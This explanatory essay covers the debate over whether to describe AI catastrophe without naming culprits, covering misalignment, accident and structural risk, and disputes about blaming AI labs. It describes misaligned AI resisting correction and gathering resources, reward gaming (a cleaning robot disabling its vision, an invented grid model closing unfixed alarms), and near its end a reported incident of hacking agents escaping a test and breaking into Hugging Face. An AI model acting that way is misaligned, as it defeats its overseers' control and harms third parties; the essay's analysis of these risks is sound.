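# Describing AI catastrophe without villains: the dispute over blame, lab staff and accountability

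## What the no-villains framing says and where it came from

The no-villains framing describes AI catastrophe as something that could happen even though nobody involved wants it, with technical difficulty as the main cause. On this view, the companies developing the most capable AI models (the "labs": OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others) could cause a disaster as large as human extinction by mistake, because nobody yet knows how to make a very capable system reliably do what its makers intend. People on both sides of the dispute over this framing usually accept that lab executives don't want everyone dead, but they disagree about what follows from that.

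### How an AI system could do harm its makers did not want

The technical idea behind the framing is misalignment, which means that an AI system ends up pursuing something other than what its developers intended. *The Problem* (2025) gives a standard account. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers have worked on misalignment for two decades. Engineers do not write a modern AI system line by line, but write a learning algorithm that uses a great deal of data to adjust a neural network until its outputs score well. This process selects for behaviour, and it gives engineers no reliable way to check which internal goals produce that behaviour. Those goals may be rough stand-ins that match the intended goal only under training conditions. MIRI compares them to the human taste for sugar and fat, which was a decent guide to nutrition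 until people learned to manufacture junk food.

If a very capable system works towards long-term results, people who might correct it or switch it off are obstacles, while money, computing power and influence are useful, whatever the result is. A system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore tend to resist correction and gather resources, with no hatred of anyone and no instruction to do so. MIRI's example of relentless pursuit without feeling is the chess program Stockfish, which never goes easy on an opponent. Developers usually get software right by watching it fail and trying again, but a failure here may not allow another attempt. Steven Adler, who has worked in AI safety for nearly a decade, contrasts this with spacecraft, where a failed landing sets a project back a few years and hundreds of millions of dollars, after which you can buy another attempt.

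People disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments do not step in. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives a much milder assessment. Its author, who says he speaks for neither OpenAI nor Harvard, thinks that today's models misread instructions or take forbidden shortcuts to complete a task, but do not covertly pursue unrelated goals, so developers can still use models to monitor one another. He cannot rule out worse from stronger systems, and he adds that even this bounded kind of failure could do extreme harm in high-stakes uses. Both views describe harm that nobody ordered, which is a sufficient starting point for the no-villains framing.

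### Accident, misuse, structure

Accident risk is the risk that an AI system does serious harm its developers did not intend. A much-cited source for the idea is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). Four of its six authors worked at Google Brain or OpenAI, and Dario Amodei now runs Anthropic, so the vocabulary came in large part from inside the industry. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind but the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". Its running example is an office cleaning robot. The designer may have given the robot the wrong objective, so that it knocks over a vase because that is faster, or disables its own vision so that it finds no mess to clean. The designer may know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough. Or the objective may be right,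 but the robot learns badly and tries using a wet mop on an electrical outlet.

Amodei and colleagues chose these modest examples deliberately. They thought that talk of superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals had led to needless speculation, and they wanted problems on which people could run experiments. Their definition also covers harm that arises when designers "are not careful about the learning process", so an accident in this sense is unintended but not necessarily blameless. However, the definition mentions nobody besides the designer. Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by the point in the design process at which something went wrong, which leaves out managers, deadlines and competitors. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) takes up this weakness by matching three of the original problems with real cases and examining what the technical categories fail to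 address.

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used "accident" for failures of fragile machine learning in power plants, hospitals and weapons. Some people worried about extinction saw the word as a way to make their concern sound less strange. In the comments on *An intervention to shape policy dialogue*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that researchers might agree to prevent "AI accidents" while thinking of self-driving cars. The phrase is ambiguous, since it can refer to anything from a minor car crash to human extinction.

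Misuse risk is the risk that a bad actor will deliberately use an AI system to do harm, for example by forging a political video or fitting a drone with a bomb. According to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), analysts by then usually divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, both political scientists, thought this division left out a great deal. Both categories direct attention to the last link in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved.

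Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective to those of misuse and accident. Structural risk arises from the surrounding incentives and competition, not from one decision or one system. Their historical example is the European railway network of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. On one well-known (and still debated) reading, the railways helped to bring on a world war while working exactly as designed. The way to tell the perspectives apart is to ask whether the risk would fall if one person behaved differently. If a malicious user loses access, or an engineer becomes more patient and more competent, the risk of misuse or accident should fall. Where the causes are structural, changing one person's behaviour leaves the danger about the same, because someone else in the same position will do what that person used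 to do. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may matter more than whatever set off the snow.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best example is a real accident from early 2018, when an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first saw a purely technical failure and blamed a brittle vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe allow that more engineers might have helped, but the pressure came from career concerns and market competition.

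*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post on which the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone collaborated, argues against classing the Uber crash as either an accident or a structural risk, because any risk can be looked at structurally and the crash involved both incompetence and bad incentives. This seems right, and a structural account can do without villains as easily as a technical one. The 2026 essay offers the guess that if AI does end badly, it will be through a "hot mess" of many causes. It too uses the example of the First World War, whose scale no party to it had intended. Neither this account nor the cleaning robot example has a culprit, but they call for very different remedies.

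### Three claims that travel together

People who say that AI catastrophe has no villains may mean any of three things, and they often slide from one to another.

The causal claim is that an AI catastrophe can happen without anyone intending it. Advocates report that listeners resist this idea. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, describes the problem in the comments under Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), a post that objects to the word "accident" ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Byrnes distinguishes between an AI that kills everyone when the people who turned it on did not want that, and one that kills everyone when they did. He writes that newcomers keep assuming he means the second case, even after he has told them twenty-five times that he means the first. In the same thread, Rob Bensinger counts it as an "accident" even when a would-be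 dictator fails to control his own AI, because the dictator's aims make no difference to the result. The causal claim therefore allows for villains, as long as their bad intentions are not what causes the catastrophe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of MIRI's leading figures, hold this claim in its strongest form. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that if any company or group anywhere builds a superintelligence (an AI that far surpasses humans at everything) with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They repeat this thesis in *March to Stop Superintelligence*, on the book's website. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, an entry in the book's online supplement, they say that it doesn't matter whether good or bad people get there first, or how careful the winners claim to be. They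 add that an AI doesn't get its preferences from whoever happens to be closest to it.

That goes well beyond saying that malice is unnecessary. It makes even good intentions irrelevant to the outcome, and it rests on the technical premise that no developer can currently give a superintelligence the goals they want. If developers can steer such a system even fairly well, it matters who is steering. The 2026 essay discusses that worry at length, describing a few people who use obedient AI to take over a democracy.

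The moral claim is that nobody is much to blame. Yudkowsky and Soares show most clearly that this doesn't follow from the causal claim, because they accept the causal claim and reject the moral one. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, also from the supplement, they compare the labs with bridge engineers, who generally aim to keep the chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at between 10 and 25 percent, and his company continues to build AI. They write that a bridge with those odds of killing a single person would be "closer to a homicide than to normal engineering practice". Nobody in the comparison wants the bridge to fall. Yudkowsky and Soares condemn going ahead while knowing the odds, and bad intent would add little to that condemnation.

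The same text says that the people in charge of AI are not especially reckless by the standards of start-up founders. It calls what they are doing "normal human behavior", a mix of optimism, status, habituation to risk and not quite believing their own words. This description is compatible with the word "homicide" once blame depends on what people do, not on whether they are wicked, though the pairing can seem odd because the word is not usually applied to ordinary people doing an ordinary thing.

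Lab staff have made it hard to present the danger as unforeseen. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent, and that the company was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. His statement fits the causal claim, since it describes a harm that is foreseen and unwanted but may happen anyway. The writer Cal Newport read it as an admission and quoted it in a piece built around the charge that the company had threatened billions of lives.

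The strategic claim is that advocates should avoid naming culprits, whatever they privately think of them. This is advice about persuasion, so it needs evidence about audiences, which theories of misalignment or blame can't supply. Someone could think lab executives are gravely at fault and still not say so, because they need the executives' engineers to listen. The reverse is also possible. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares describes two camps that disagree about tone. Incrementalists think moderation preserves relationships with industry, academia and government, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of hedged messages and might respond to a blunt one.

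Speaking bluntly about the danger of AI is different from speaking bluntly about the people behind it. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares urges those who work on AI policy to say what they actually believe about the threat, loudly and often. A reply, *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working…*, agrees with Soares but argues that this is only half the job, because advocates must also pass moral judgment on the "flesh-and-blood people" who lead, staff, fund and defend the AI industry. Asking for this as a second step suggests that Soares's advice does not already include it.

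### One release, told three ways

An invented case shows how much these claims differ. A company builds a model that helps electricity utilities run their control rooms. It plans ten weeks of safety testing, but after a rival announces a similar product, the chief executive cuts the testing to four weeks and the company releases the model. The company trained the model to keep the number of open alarms low, and two months after release it begins closing alarms for faults that nobody has fixed. A regional grid fails in midwinter and people die, though no bad actor misused or tampered with the system.

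An engineer might write that the training objective rewarded a low alarm count, and that closing an alarm was an easier way to lower the count than getting the fault repaired. The engineer might compare this to the cleaning robot with its vision disabled, and recommend a better objective and closer oversight of what the model does. That account is correct, but it leaves out that a person decided to drop six weeks of testing.

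A lawyer for the families would start with the chief executive's decision to cut testing to keep pace with a rival. The company had judged ten weeks necessary, and he or she cut six of them. The people who died had no say in that decision. However, the lost weeks might not have made any difference. If no test known at the time could have exposed the fault, the decision was still a bad one, but it doesn't explain the deaths, which might have happened even after the full ten weeks of testing.

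An economist could tell the story without focusing on the model or the executive. Utilities were about to sign long contracts, and whichever company came second would lose them. Had this company waited, its rival would probably have released something just as poorly tested. This version helps explain why such things might keep happening, and it supports rules that bind every company at once. But it relies heavily on an uncertain claim about what the rival would have done, which the chief executive could also use as an excuse. It also leaves out that competition did not force the company to go ahead and that somebody signed the release.

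The no-villains framing is closest to an engineer's account of the same facts, and people disagree about its uses and drawbacks. Its defenders say that it is accurate, that it corrects newcomers' assumption that somebody must want the disaster, and that lab staff will listen to it. Ethics critics, researchers who prioritize present harms and corporate power and distrust talk of extinction, say it obscures the companies' responsibility by presenting the problem as a technical puzzle. Pause campaigners, who accept the risk of extinction and want to halt development of the most advanced AI, say the public will not act against a danger if nobody is named as responsible. Others, including Krueger, agree that nobody wants the catastrophe but still hold developers responsible, because people can be negligent or reckless without wishing anyone harm.

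## The case for leaving villains out

Defenders of the no-villains framing argue that it helps newcomers understand the danger, that searching for culprits tends to miss the real causes, that attacks fall hardest on the companies that talk most openly, and that treating people as enemies makes them more likely to act like enemies. People who make these arguments sometimes support blame too. Andrew Critch, one of the strongest opponents of hostility towards labs, also wanted regulators to stop Microsoft from training any large AI models.

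### Telling newcomers what the danger is

In the thread under Krueger's post, Steven Byrnes says newcomers keep hearing a story of deliberate killing however often he corrects them. He suggests that an AI killing people against its makers' wishes sounds to them like weird science fiction, while somebody using an AI as a weapon sounds like something that could really happen, so they assume he means the second. The mistake matters because it changes what people think would help. If the danger is a murderer with a powerful tool, the remedy is to keep the tool in decent hands, and a lab run by decent people looks like part of the solution.

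A 2023 forum post titled *Proposal* recommended "accident risk" as the public name for the danger and argued for it with two invented conversations. In the first, Alice hears that Bob worries about existential risk from AI and assumes he means misuse. Bob compares it to nuclear explosions, then to the old fear that a bomb would set the atmosphere on fire, then brings up "instrumental convergence" (the technical name for MIRI's point that power is useful for almost any goal), but Alice keeps coming back to misuse. In the second, Bob says "accident risk" at the start. Alice thinks of car crashes and industrial accidents and asks whether more laboratory testing would help. When Bob says the damage would spread far beyond the lab, she thinks of weapons tests and biohazards herself. The post guesses, without a test on real listeners, that Alice has about a 10 percent chance of looking into the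 subject after the first conversation and a 30 percent chance after the second.

The same post makes a better argument by analogy with heavy machinery. People don't let a factory run a dangerous machine just because an expert has a brilliant safety plan, the owner means well, or Chinese workers might otherwise be the ones injured. They expect outside checks on the risk. In this sense, calling a catastrophe an "accident" holds a company to a higher standard than calling it "misuse", because good intentions do little to excuse an unsafe machine.

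*An intervention to shape policy dialogue*, the older essay on the same theme, argues that the phrase "AI accidents" rules out malice from the start and covers events of widely varying severity. The least severe have already happened, such as racist algorithms and the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading briefly sent American share prices plunging. A more serious example is a household robot that is told to "cook something for dinner" and cooks the cat, and the most serious is a superintelligence with a badly designed goal. A sceptic who doubts the most severe cases can still agree that engineers should prevent the lesser ones. The essay suggests that this would help most in hierarchical places such as government departments, where an official who brings up human extinction may look foolish. A meeting about AI accidents of every size would include the largest by default.

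The word "accident" has problems of its own. One commenter under *Proposal* liked it for public use but noted that an accident is usually a departure from some safe normal course, whereas people who worry about misaligned AI tend to expect disaster unless developers do something difficult and get it right. Another commenter found the word far too mild. "To me, that sounds like war," this commenter wrote, comparing a hostile superintelligence to an alien god coming through a portal that a greedy and overconfident human has probably opened on purpose. Still, the same commenter didn't think the big labs were necessarily choosing wrongly. Krueger adds that unless a speaker mentions incentives, listeners tend to picture either a machine that wakes up and goes rogue or ordinary unreliable software.

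Even with those problems, the clarity argument is the easiest of the four to accept, because it supports only the causal claim. A speaker can make that claim in one sentence and then say who took the risk and why they shouldn't have.

### Looking for the wrong cause

High rents are an example of how a search for villains can go wrong. Landlords can charge so much because housing is scarce, partly because homeowners, most of whom aren't landlords, protest against new construction. But someone who sees high rents and people sleeping on the street, and knows that landlords set the rents, may conclude that landlords are behaving badly. Shaming landlords doesn't reduce the shortage. It is also hard to change people's minds about this, because anyone who says the problem is more complicated seems to be defending landlords.

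This is the structural perspective that Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended, applied to campaigning, and some forecasts of AI catastrophe make it look important. Andrew Critch had spent about twelve years trying to reduce the risk of human extinction, including time at MIRI, when he wrote *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023). He put the chance of extinction from a single out-of-control AI at 15 to 25 percent. He put about 50 percent on a slower extinction that begins some years after companies have built AI systems that obey their makers and users. In this scenario, humanity gradually loses control of the world economy, and a combination of pollution, exhausted resources and armed conflict, all sped up by AI, kills everyone.

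If Critch is right, more than half of the danger comes from interactions among many obedient systems, and no lab's safety team can remove that part by making its own model behave. A public that has learned to look for the reckless lab would see well-behaved products and relax. In the thread under Krueger's post, Byrnes imagines two countries at war that each tell an AI to win. Both systems do as they are told, and everyone dies in the crossfire. He would not call this an accident or misuse, and he doesn't necessarily think either side was a bad actor.

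Critch's percentages are personal guesses, and he says his views don't match those of any group. A more serious problem is that finding the structure often means finding opponents too. Homeowners who fight construction have an interest in keeping prices high, and the politicians who listen to them know it. An analyst who traces high rents to zoning rules still has people to argue with, though different ones. Likewise, someone who blames competition among labs for rushed testing has to ask who lobbies against rules that would bind all the labs. So the argument from diagnosis is a good reason to look hard before naming anyone, but not to rule out naming people altogether, because incentives act through people, and some of those people work to keep the incentives as they are.

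### Why safety advocates sided with the labs

Scott Alexander wrote the best-known account of why safety advocates did not simply attack the companies. "Why Not Slow AI Progress?", published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2022, answers what he called the most common question on his AI safety posts. He asks readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as one "fossil fuel community", in which Exxon works on fossil fuel capabilities, Greenpeace works on fossil fuel safety, and everyone goes to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety worked like that, with two of the biggest safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies making AI more powerful.

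The alternative he considered was fairly gentle. If a friend took a job making AI more capable, advocates might glare a little instead of getting excited. They might also push for rules heavy enough to hamstring the industry, as Europe had done with genetically modified crops and the United States with nuclear power. He ruled out anything violent or illegal because it would be the quickest way to lose all support.

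Part of his explanation for why this wasn't happening is that people worried about AI had helped to start the companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence in 2007. OpenAI's founders presented it as a safer place to develop the technology, and when some of its safety researchers left to found Anthropic, they raised $580 million. According to Alexander, most of that came from rationalists (an online community that grew up around the forum LessWrong) and effective altruists (who try to work out how to do the most good). People who had helped to found and fund the labs could hardly treat them as outsiders.

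The rest of the explanation is that a shaming campaign would do the most damage to the companies whose leaders and staff were most capable of feeling shame, which in 2022 were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their leaders gave in or their staff quit, the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook and Salesforce, which cared less about safety. Alexander asked readers to choose between OpenAI building superintelligence in 2040, Facebook building it in 2044 and China building it in 2048. He said that he had made up the dates, and that a delay of thirty years might change the answer.

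Safety advocates also had something to lose by turning against the companies, which funded safety teams that did good work and gave those teams access to the latest models. Most AI researchers outside the field were neutral or friendly towards it, and Alexander feared that declaring war on the companies would make them see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists, as a faction out to destroy their way of life. The oilmen were the only evidence he offered for this prediction about how researchers and lab staff react to blame. He also hoped the labs might agree to stopgaps, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results, which one team was already discussing with the labs. He judged the argument for turning against the companies "pretty slim".

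Alexander did not claim that lab leaders were innocent. He wrote that OpenAI's creation had probably started a race with DeepMind, and that Anthropic would probably eventually build what it had warned about. His argument is about leverage. It works only if the more conscientious companies are in front and stay conscientious while they compete, and if the companies continue to reciprocate.

By the spring of 2023, advocates could no longer keep the whole argument inside one community. ChatGPT had made AI a public matter. An open letter signed by Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, among others, had called for a six-month halt to work on the next generation of systems. Fortune's *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (2023) described protesters who wanted companies to stop work on human-level AI until scientists could make it safe, and others picketing Google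 DeepMind's headquarters in London.

### Attacking the company that talks

Critch published his post on 24 May 2023, in the middle of those protests. He had signed the letter calling for a halt, and he defended people's right to protest, though he thought the timing was poor. But he argued that OpenAI was getting far more criticism than it deserved relative to other labs, because it gave critics so much material. Anyone could use its products and quote its public statements, and its executives had talked about the danger in testimony to Congress. A lab that said and released little was harder to attack. Critch called this "shooting the messenger" and warned that it would teach companies to be less forthright, which would leave the public knowing less about the risk.

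Critch was less patient with Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. He called its deployment of AI models reckless, proposed that federal agencies ban it from deploying them at scale or training large ones, and hoped that more responsible investors would buy OpenAI back from it. One of the first commenters to reply found this difference in treatment odd, since Microsoft could act as it did only because OpenAI had chosen it as a partner. The commenter thought the results had been fairly predictable, and said that OpenAI might still be getting too much abuse, but that any overall judgement of the company had to include its choice of partner.

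A longer reply disputed that OpenAI was a messenger, arguing that it had helped create the danger Critch thanked it for reporting. The reply described two deliberately oversimplified worlds. In the first, human-level AI arrives when computing power becomes cheap enough, whatever any single company does. OpenAI's early releases are then purely beneficial, because they show everyone what is coming and give safety researchers something to study. In the second, human-level AI depends on a series of inventions, and OpenAI's bet on making its language models much bigger brought human-level AI closer and left safety researchers less time. The commenter thought reality was nearer to the second world and guessed, without much confidence, that OpenAI had shortened the time available by three to seven years. The commenter credited OpenAI for its charter and for publishing its thinking about risk, and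 ranked it at perhaps the 90th percentile of the companies that might have existed in its place, but thought this was not nearly enough to make up for the lost years.

Another participant passed on an argument from a private chat, preserved in a second copy of the thread, that distinguishes good effects that follow an action from good effects that would not have happened without it. On this view, some AI product would have frightened the public sooner or later, but OpenAI did cause the race between companies.

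OpenAI also had defenders. One guessed that Google was only about six months from a similar release. Another argued that most safety research before large language models was a dead end, so the years supposedly lost because of OpenAI weren't worth much. Someone else asked why, by Critch's reasoning, Microsoft didn't deserve even more praise, since its Bing chatbot had misbehaved more visibly than ChatGPT and so gave a stronger warning. The reply was that people worry more when a company tries hard and still fails than when it obviously rushed.

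Nobody can rerun the history to find out who is right, but Critch's argument doesn't depend on OpenAI being innocent. It depends only on separating criticism of what a company builds from criticism of what it admits. If a lab is attacked every time an executive says that the technology could kill people, while silent labs are not, executives will talk less. Criticism of a release or a partnership doesn't have that effect. But campaigners naturally combine the two, because an admission of danger is the best evidence that going ahead is reckless. The protesters in Fortune's account, for example, called it particularly crazy that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the worst case was "lights out for all of us" and was still building more advanced systems.

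Altman's next move does not fit the prediction very well. Under Critch's post, one commenter forecast that lab leaders would find a way to express more concern before the end of 2023. Six days after the post appeared, Altman signed a statement about reducing the risk of extinction from AI, issued by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The statement was so short that *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) quoted all of it in a single sentence. So a month of protests and attacks did not silence Altman. But this is weak evidence, because one sentence about a shared global problem commits a company to very little, and the admissions that matter most to outsiders are about a lab's own systems and mistakes.

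Critch gave a second example of hostility making people worse to argue with. He had once found the views of Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thoughtful and reasonable. He wrote that from roughly 2015 to 2020, many safety advocates were incredibly rude to LeCun, online and in private. By 2023 Critch thought LeCun's public statements about AI risk had become much lower in quality, and he held many of LeCun's opponents responsible. He regretted not objecting sooner, and he feared that mistreatment by the public would have the same effect on Altman, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

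One commenter said that this gave LeCun "way too much credit", because other people's rudeness doesn't excuse repeating arguments after someone has shown what is wrong with them. The commenter later worked out why the point had been so upsetting. If experts can lower their standards as far as they like and keep their reputations, the commenter reasoned, the public can no longer tell an expert from a confident person with a platform. Another participant thought the thread was confusing who deserved blame with how to behave from now on. This participant agreed with Critch that rudeness rarely wins over the person you are talking to, though sometimes the people you want to win over are the audience. The participant also admitted to nearly publishing a very hostile post, which they toned down only because others read the drafts.

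The LeCun story is the weakest part of Critch's case. He gives no examples of the rudeness, so readers can't judge how bad it was, and people can hold a view for years for reasons unrelated to how strangers treat them. His advice to be civil to people you want to persuade is sensible without the story.

### Treating people as enemies

In the 2026 post *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, Critch makes the more general argument that promoting enmity leads to conflict and conflict leads to catastrophe. Critch does not object to conflict as such, since two groups in a serious conflict can still look for a settlement that suits both, while enemies generally stop looking.

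Critch uses "promoting enmity" to mean drawing attention to hostility in ways that make it more likely. A speaker can do this without lying or belonging to either side. Critch illustrates this with a scale on which Alice talks about two groups, X and Y. At the bottom, a member of a third group privately asks her whether the leaders of X and Y hate each other, and she says she isn't sure or would rather leave the question to them. At the second step, she tells a colleague with no connection to either group that the two leaders basically hate each other. At the third, she says it to several colleagues who do have connections. At the fourth, she announces at a meeting with both groups present that X and Y obviously want to destroy each other if they can. At the top, she writes a prominent social media post telling X's leader that Y's leader "hates you and wants to destroy you".

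Groups that start out believing they must destroy each other to get what they want are more likely to try than groups that expect to find a deal, and what third parties say can strengthen or weaken that belief. In an extreme example from Critch, Alice becomes convinced that Bob's utility function is the negative of her own, so that whatever is good for him is equally bad for her. She then believes that no agreement could leave them both better off, and has no reason to look for one. If she is wrong, she will miss every deal that was available. Critch means this to apply to AI systems as well as people.

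Most of Critch's evidence comes from private conversations with activists, which he thought it would be impolite to describe. He guesses that perhaps hundreds of people promote enmity to some degree. His one public example is a message in which Eliezer Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the leaders of AI companies would discard him "like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch doubts that they would, but he was more struck that none of the top replies asked whether it helps to set military leaders and AI developers against each other, even if the claim is true. He suggests that bystanders object mildly, for instance by saying that a remark seems to promote enmity more than it resolves a conflict. He expects them to be accused of "tone policing", and answers that policing involves a threat, which a mild objection does not.

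Critch tries to show only that one harmful pathway exists, which is a weaker claim than his title suggests. He believes that promoting enmity is raising the risk of extinction, but he admits that the benefits of open discussion may outweigh that harm.

The strongest reply is that enmity can run in one direction. If group A already treats group B as an enemy and B hasn't noticed, B is losing, and somebody who warns B may be doing it a favour. People who promote enmity usually believe they are in this position. A second commenter went further and argued that striking back is useful because the harm it does gives an aggressor who has been getting away with it a reason to negotiate. Others answered that even then, B wastes effort on hurting A, finds it harder to show A its mistake, and may lose the fight. Readers disagreed about whether Yudkowsky's message fitted the pattern. One took it as a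 warning to politicians in general that AI leaders already saw them as an obstacle. Another thought that, if it had any effect, it would probably encourage governments to limit AI developers' safety measures in the name of sovereignty.

In *How to think about enemies*, Gabriel Alfour argues for recognising enemies. He writes that many nice, smart people refuse, almost on principle, to see anyone as an enemy, and "consistently get screwed over". His example is Greenpeace, which he says lobbies against nuclear power and carbon offsets and puts its reputation into defeating them, rather than just ranking them below other remedies for climate change. Their supporters therefore have an opponent whether they want one or not. Some of his readers thought he had judged Greenpeace too quickly, a mistake that the argument from diagnosis is meant to prevent.

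Another objection to Critch's post is about honesty. One commenter thought that the relationship between Altman and Amodei obviously went beyond ordinary competition, and that this was worth saying in public. Officials go to international summits assuming that the heads of AI companies can work together about as well as other business leaders, and researchers write plans that depend on it. If everyone who knows better keeps quiet to avoid promoting enmity, those plans will rest on a false assumption. Critch's scale does not require anyone to lie, since Alice can always decline to answer. But "I'm not sure" is a lie if she is sure, and if people who know the answer keep declining to give it, their community will be badly informed. A rule against exaggerating hostility, or announcing it for effect, would be easier to defend than a rule against mentioning it.

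The thread also debated how harshly people could condemn developers without making enemies of them. One commenter compared developers of superintelligence to a mad scientist who performs life-threatening experiments on people without their consent, and said that such people have to be restrained. Another suggested that "mass manslaughterer" was more accurate than "mass murderer". A third accepted that the developers might be doing something terrible but asked critics to condemn the conduct, not the kind of person. People who are called murderers may decide they have no reputation left to protect, and those who might have persuaded them may stop trying. The first commenter still saw no reason to choose words that researchers would like, because persuading one to quit gains only the difference between that person and a replacement. Geoffrey Miller's call to stigmatise AI work depends on a similar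 bet that outside pressure will achieve more than goodwill inside the labs.

One remark in the thread weakens the link between Critch's argument and the no-villains framing. A commenter observed that campaigners can stir up enmity by dwelling on a group's negligence, without accusing anyone of malice, so leaving villains out doesn't guarantee peace. People can also accuse a company of recklessness and demand penalties while still being ready to make a deal. Critch took much the same approach in 2023, when he proposed banning Microsoft from training large models while paying it for its stake in OpenAI.

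Since Alexander described the alliance with the labs in 2022, parts of the industry have begun attacking effective altruists. In a 2026 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mike Levine replied to someone who wanted to give the industry's political operatives the benefit of the doubt. Levine thought the operatives attacked effective altruists because they expected it to help them win, and would do so even if effective altruists sought no influence at all. He pointed to a campaign against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. The campaign used money from Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, to accuse Bores of being too close to Palantir. Levine also rejected the idea that safety advocates had started the fight, which he said makes sense only if you regard an unregulated industry as the natural order.

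If Levine is right, the one-sided enmity described in the replies to Critch is now real, and advocates who refuse to see it will probably lose elections and legislative fights to people who don't share their scruples. However, the operatives behind an attack ad and the engineers on a lab's safety team are different people, so an advocate can fight the ad in public and stay on good terms with the engineers.

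## The ethics critics' case: responsibility lies with the builders

The best-known version of the ethics critics' case is a reply to an open letter that called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, published the letter on 28 March 2023. Three days later the DAIR Institute (2023), a research group that Timnit Gebru founded, published the reply by Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four were known for "Stochastic Parrots" (2021), a paper about the harms of large language models. They think these models produce fluent text without understanding it.

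They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed in 2021. But they rejected its picture of "powerful digital minds" that society would have to adapt to. They wrote that harm from AI comes from what people and corporations do, and that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders".

### From the company to the machine

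Gebru and her co-authors attribute harm to the exploitation of workers, the taking of data on a huge scale, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They are concerned about people such as artists whose work companies used without permission, migrants who face automated surveillance at borders, and workers traumatised by filtering what the models produce. Each harm followed from a company's decision about which training data to use, what conditions to set for the filtering work, or whether to sell a system to a border agency. They see the race between labs the same way, as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", whereas the letter asked society to cope with the disruption that AI would bring.

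The critics also argue that when people describe a program as a mind, they trust it too much and start to credit it with its makers' decisions. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) shows how this happens in ordinary sentences such as "AI systems need more and more power every year", which leaves out the companies that keep building larger data centres. Bender and her co-author Nanna Inie, who studies how people use computers, recommend saying who uses a system and for what, and calling a model "good for" a task rather than "good at" it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised a similar worry in 1976, when he suggested that a researcher who had named part of his program UNDERSTAND should rename it G0034 and see whether he could still convince himself that it understood anything.

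Finally, a regulator who thinks of the system as the agent will ask what it might do and order tests of its behaviour. Those tests won't reveal whose writing went into the training data, how much the company paid the people who cleaned it, or why a hospital or police force bought the product. Gebru and her co-authors therefore asked for different rules, which would require companies to disclose their training data and model designs, make clear when media is synthetic, and answer for what their products produce. The people most affected would also have a say in what companies build.

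Some of these steps have better support than others. It is hard to deny that companies make the decisions on Gebru's list. The claim about language concerns its effect on readers, which psychologists can test by experiment, but Bender and Inie rely mostly on examples. They cite research in which people thought a machine more competent when it was called "artificial intelligence" than when it was called a "decision support system", but a person can overrate a machine and still blame the company that made it. The step about regulators is the least certain, because officials can both test a model's behaviour and demand its training data.

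### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 was a harder case for the argument than stolen artwork or biased output. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) could hack, and hundreds of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many headlines described the machines as having gone rogue. Heidy Khlaaf gave a different account in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026). She is a former OpenAI safety engineer and now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies corporate power over AI.

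According to Khlaaf, OpenAI trained the agents to break into computer systems, set them an impossible task, and gave them the tools for an attack. It then ran them in a badly secured environment with nobody watching. The agents reached the open internet and got into five of Hugging Face's datasets, probably because the answers seemed likely to be there. Khlaaf said OpenAI admitted in its own report that it had skipped minimum precautions. She called the talk of rogue agents "a very convenient framing" for OpenAI, because it excuses the company while making its product look unstoppable. She said a security researcher whose home-made worm escaped and spread across the internet would be in a lot of trouble.

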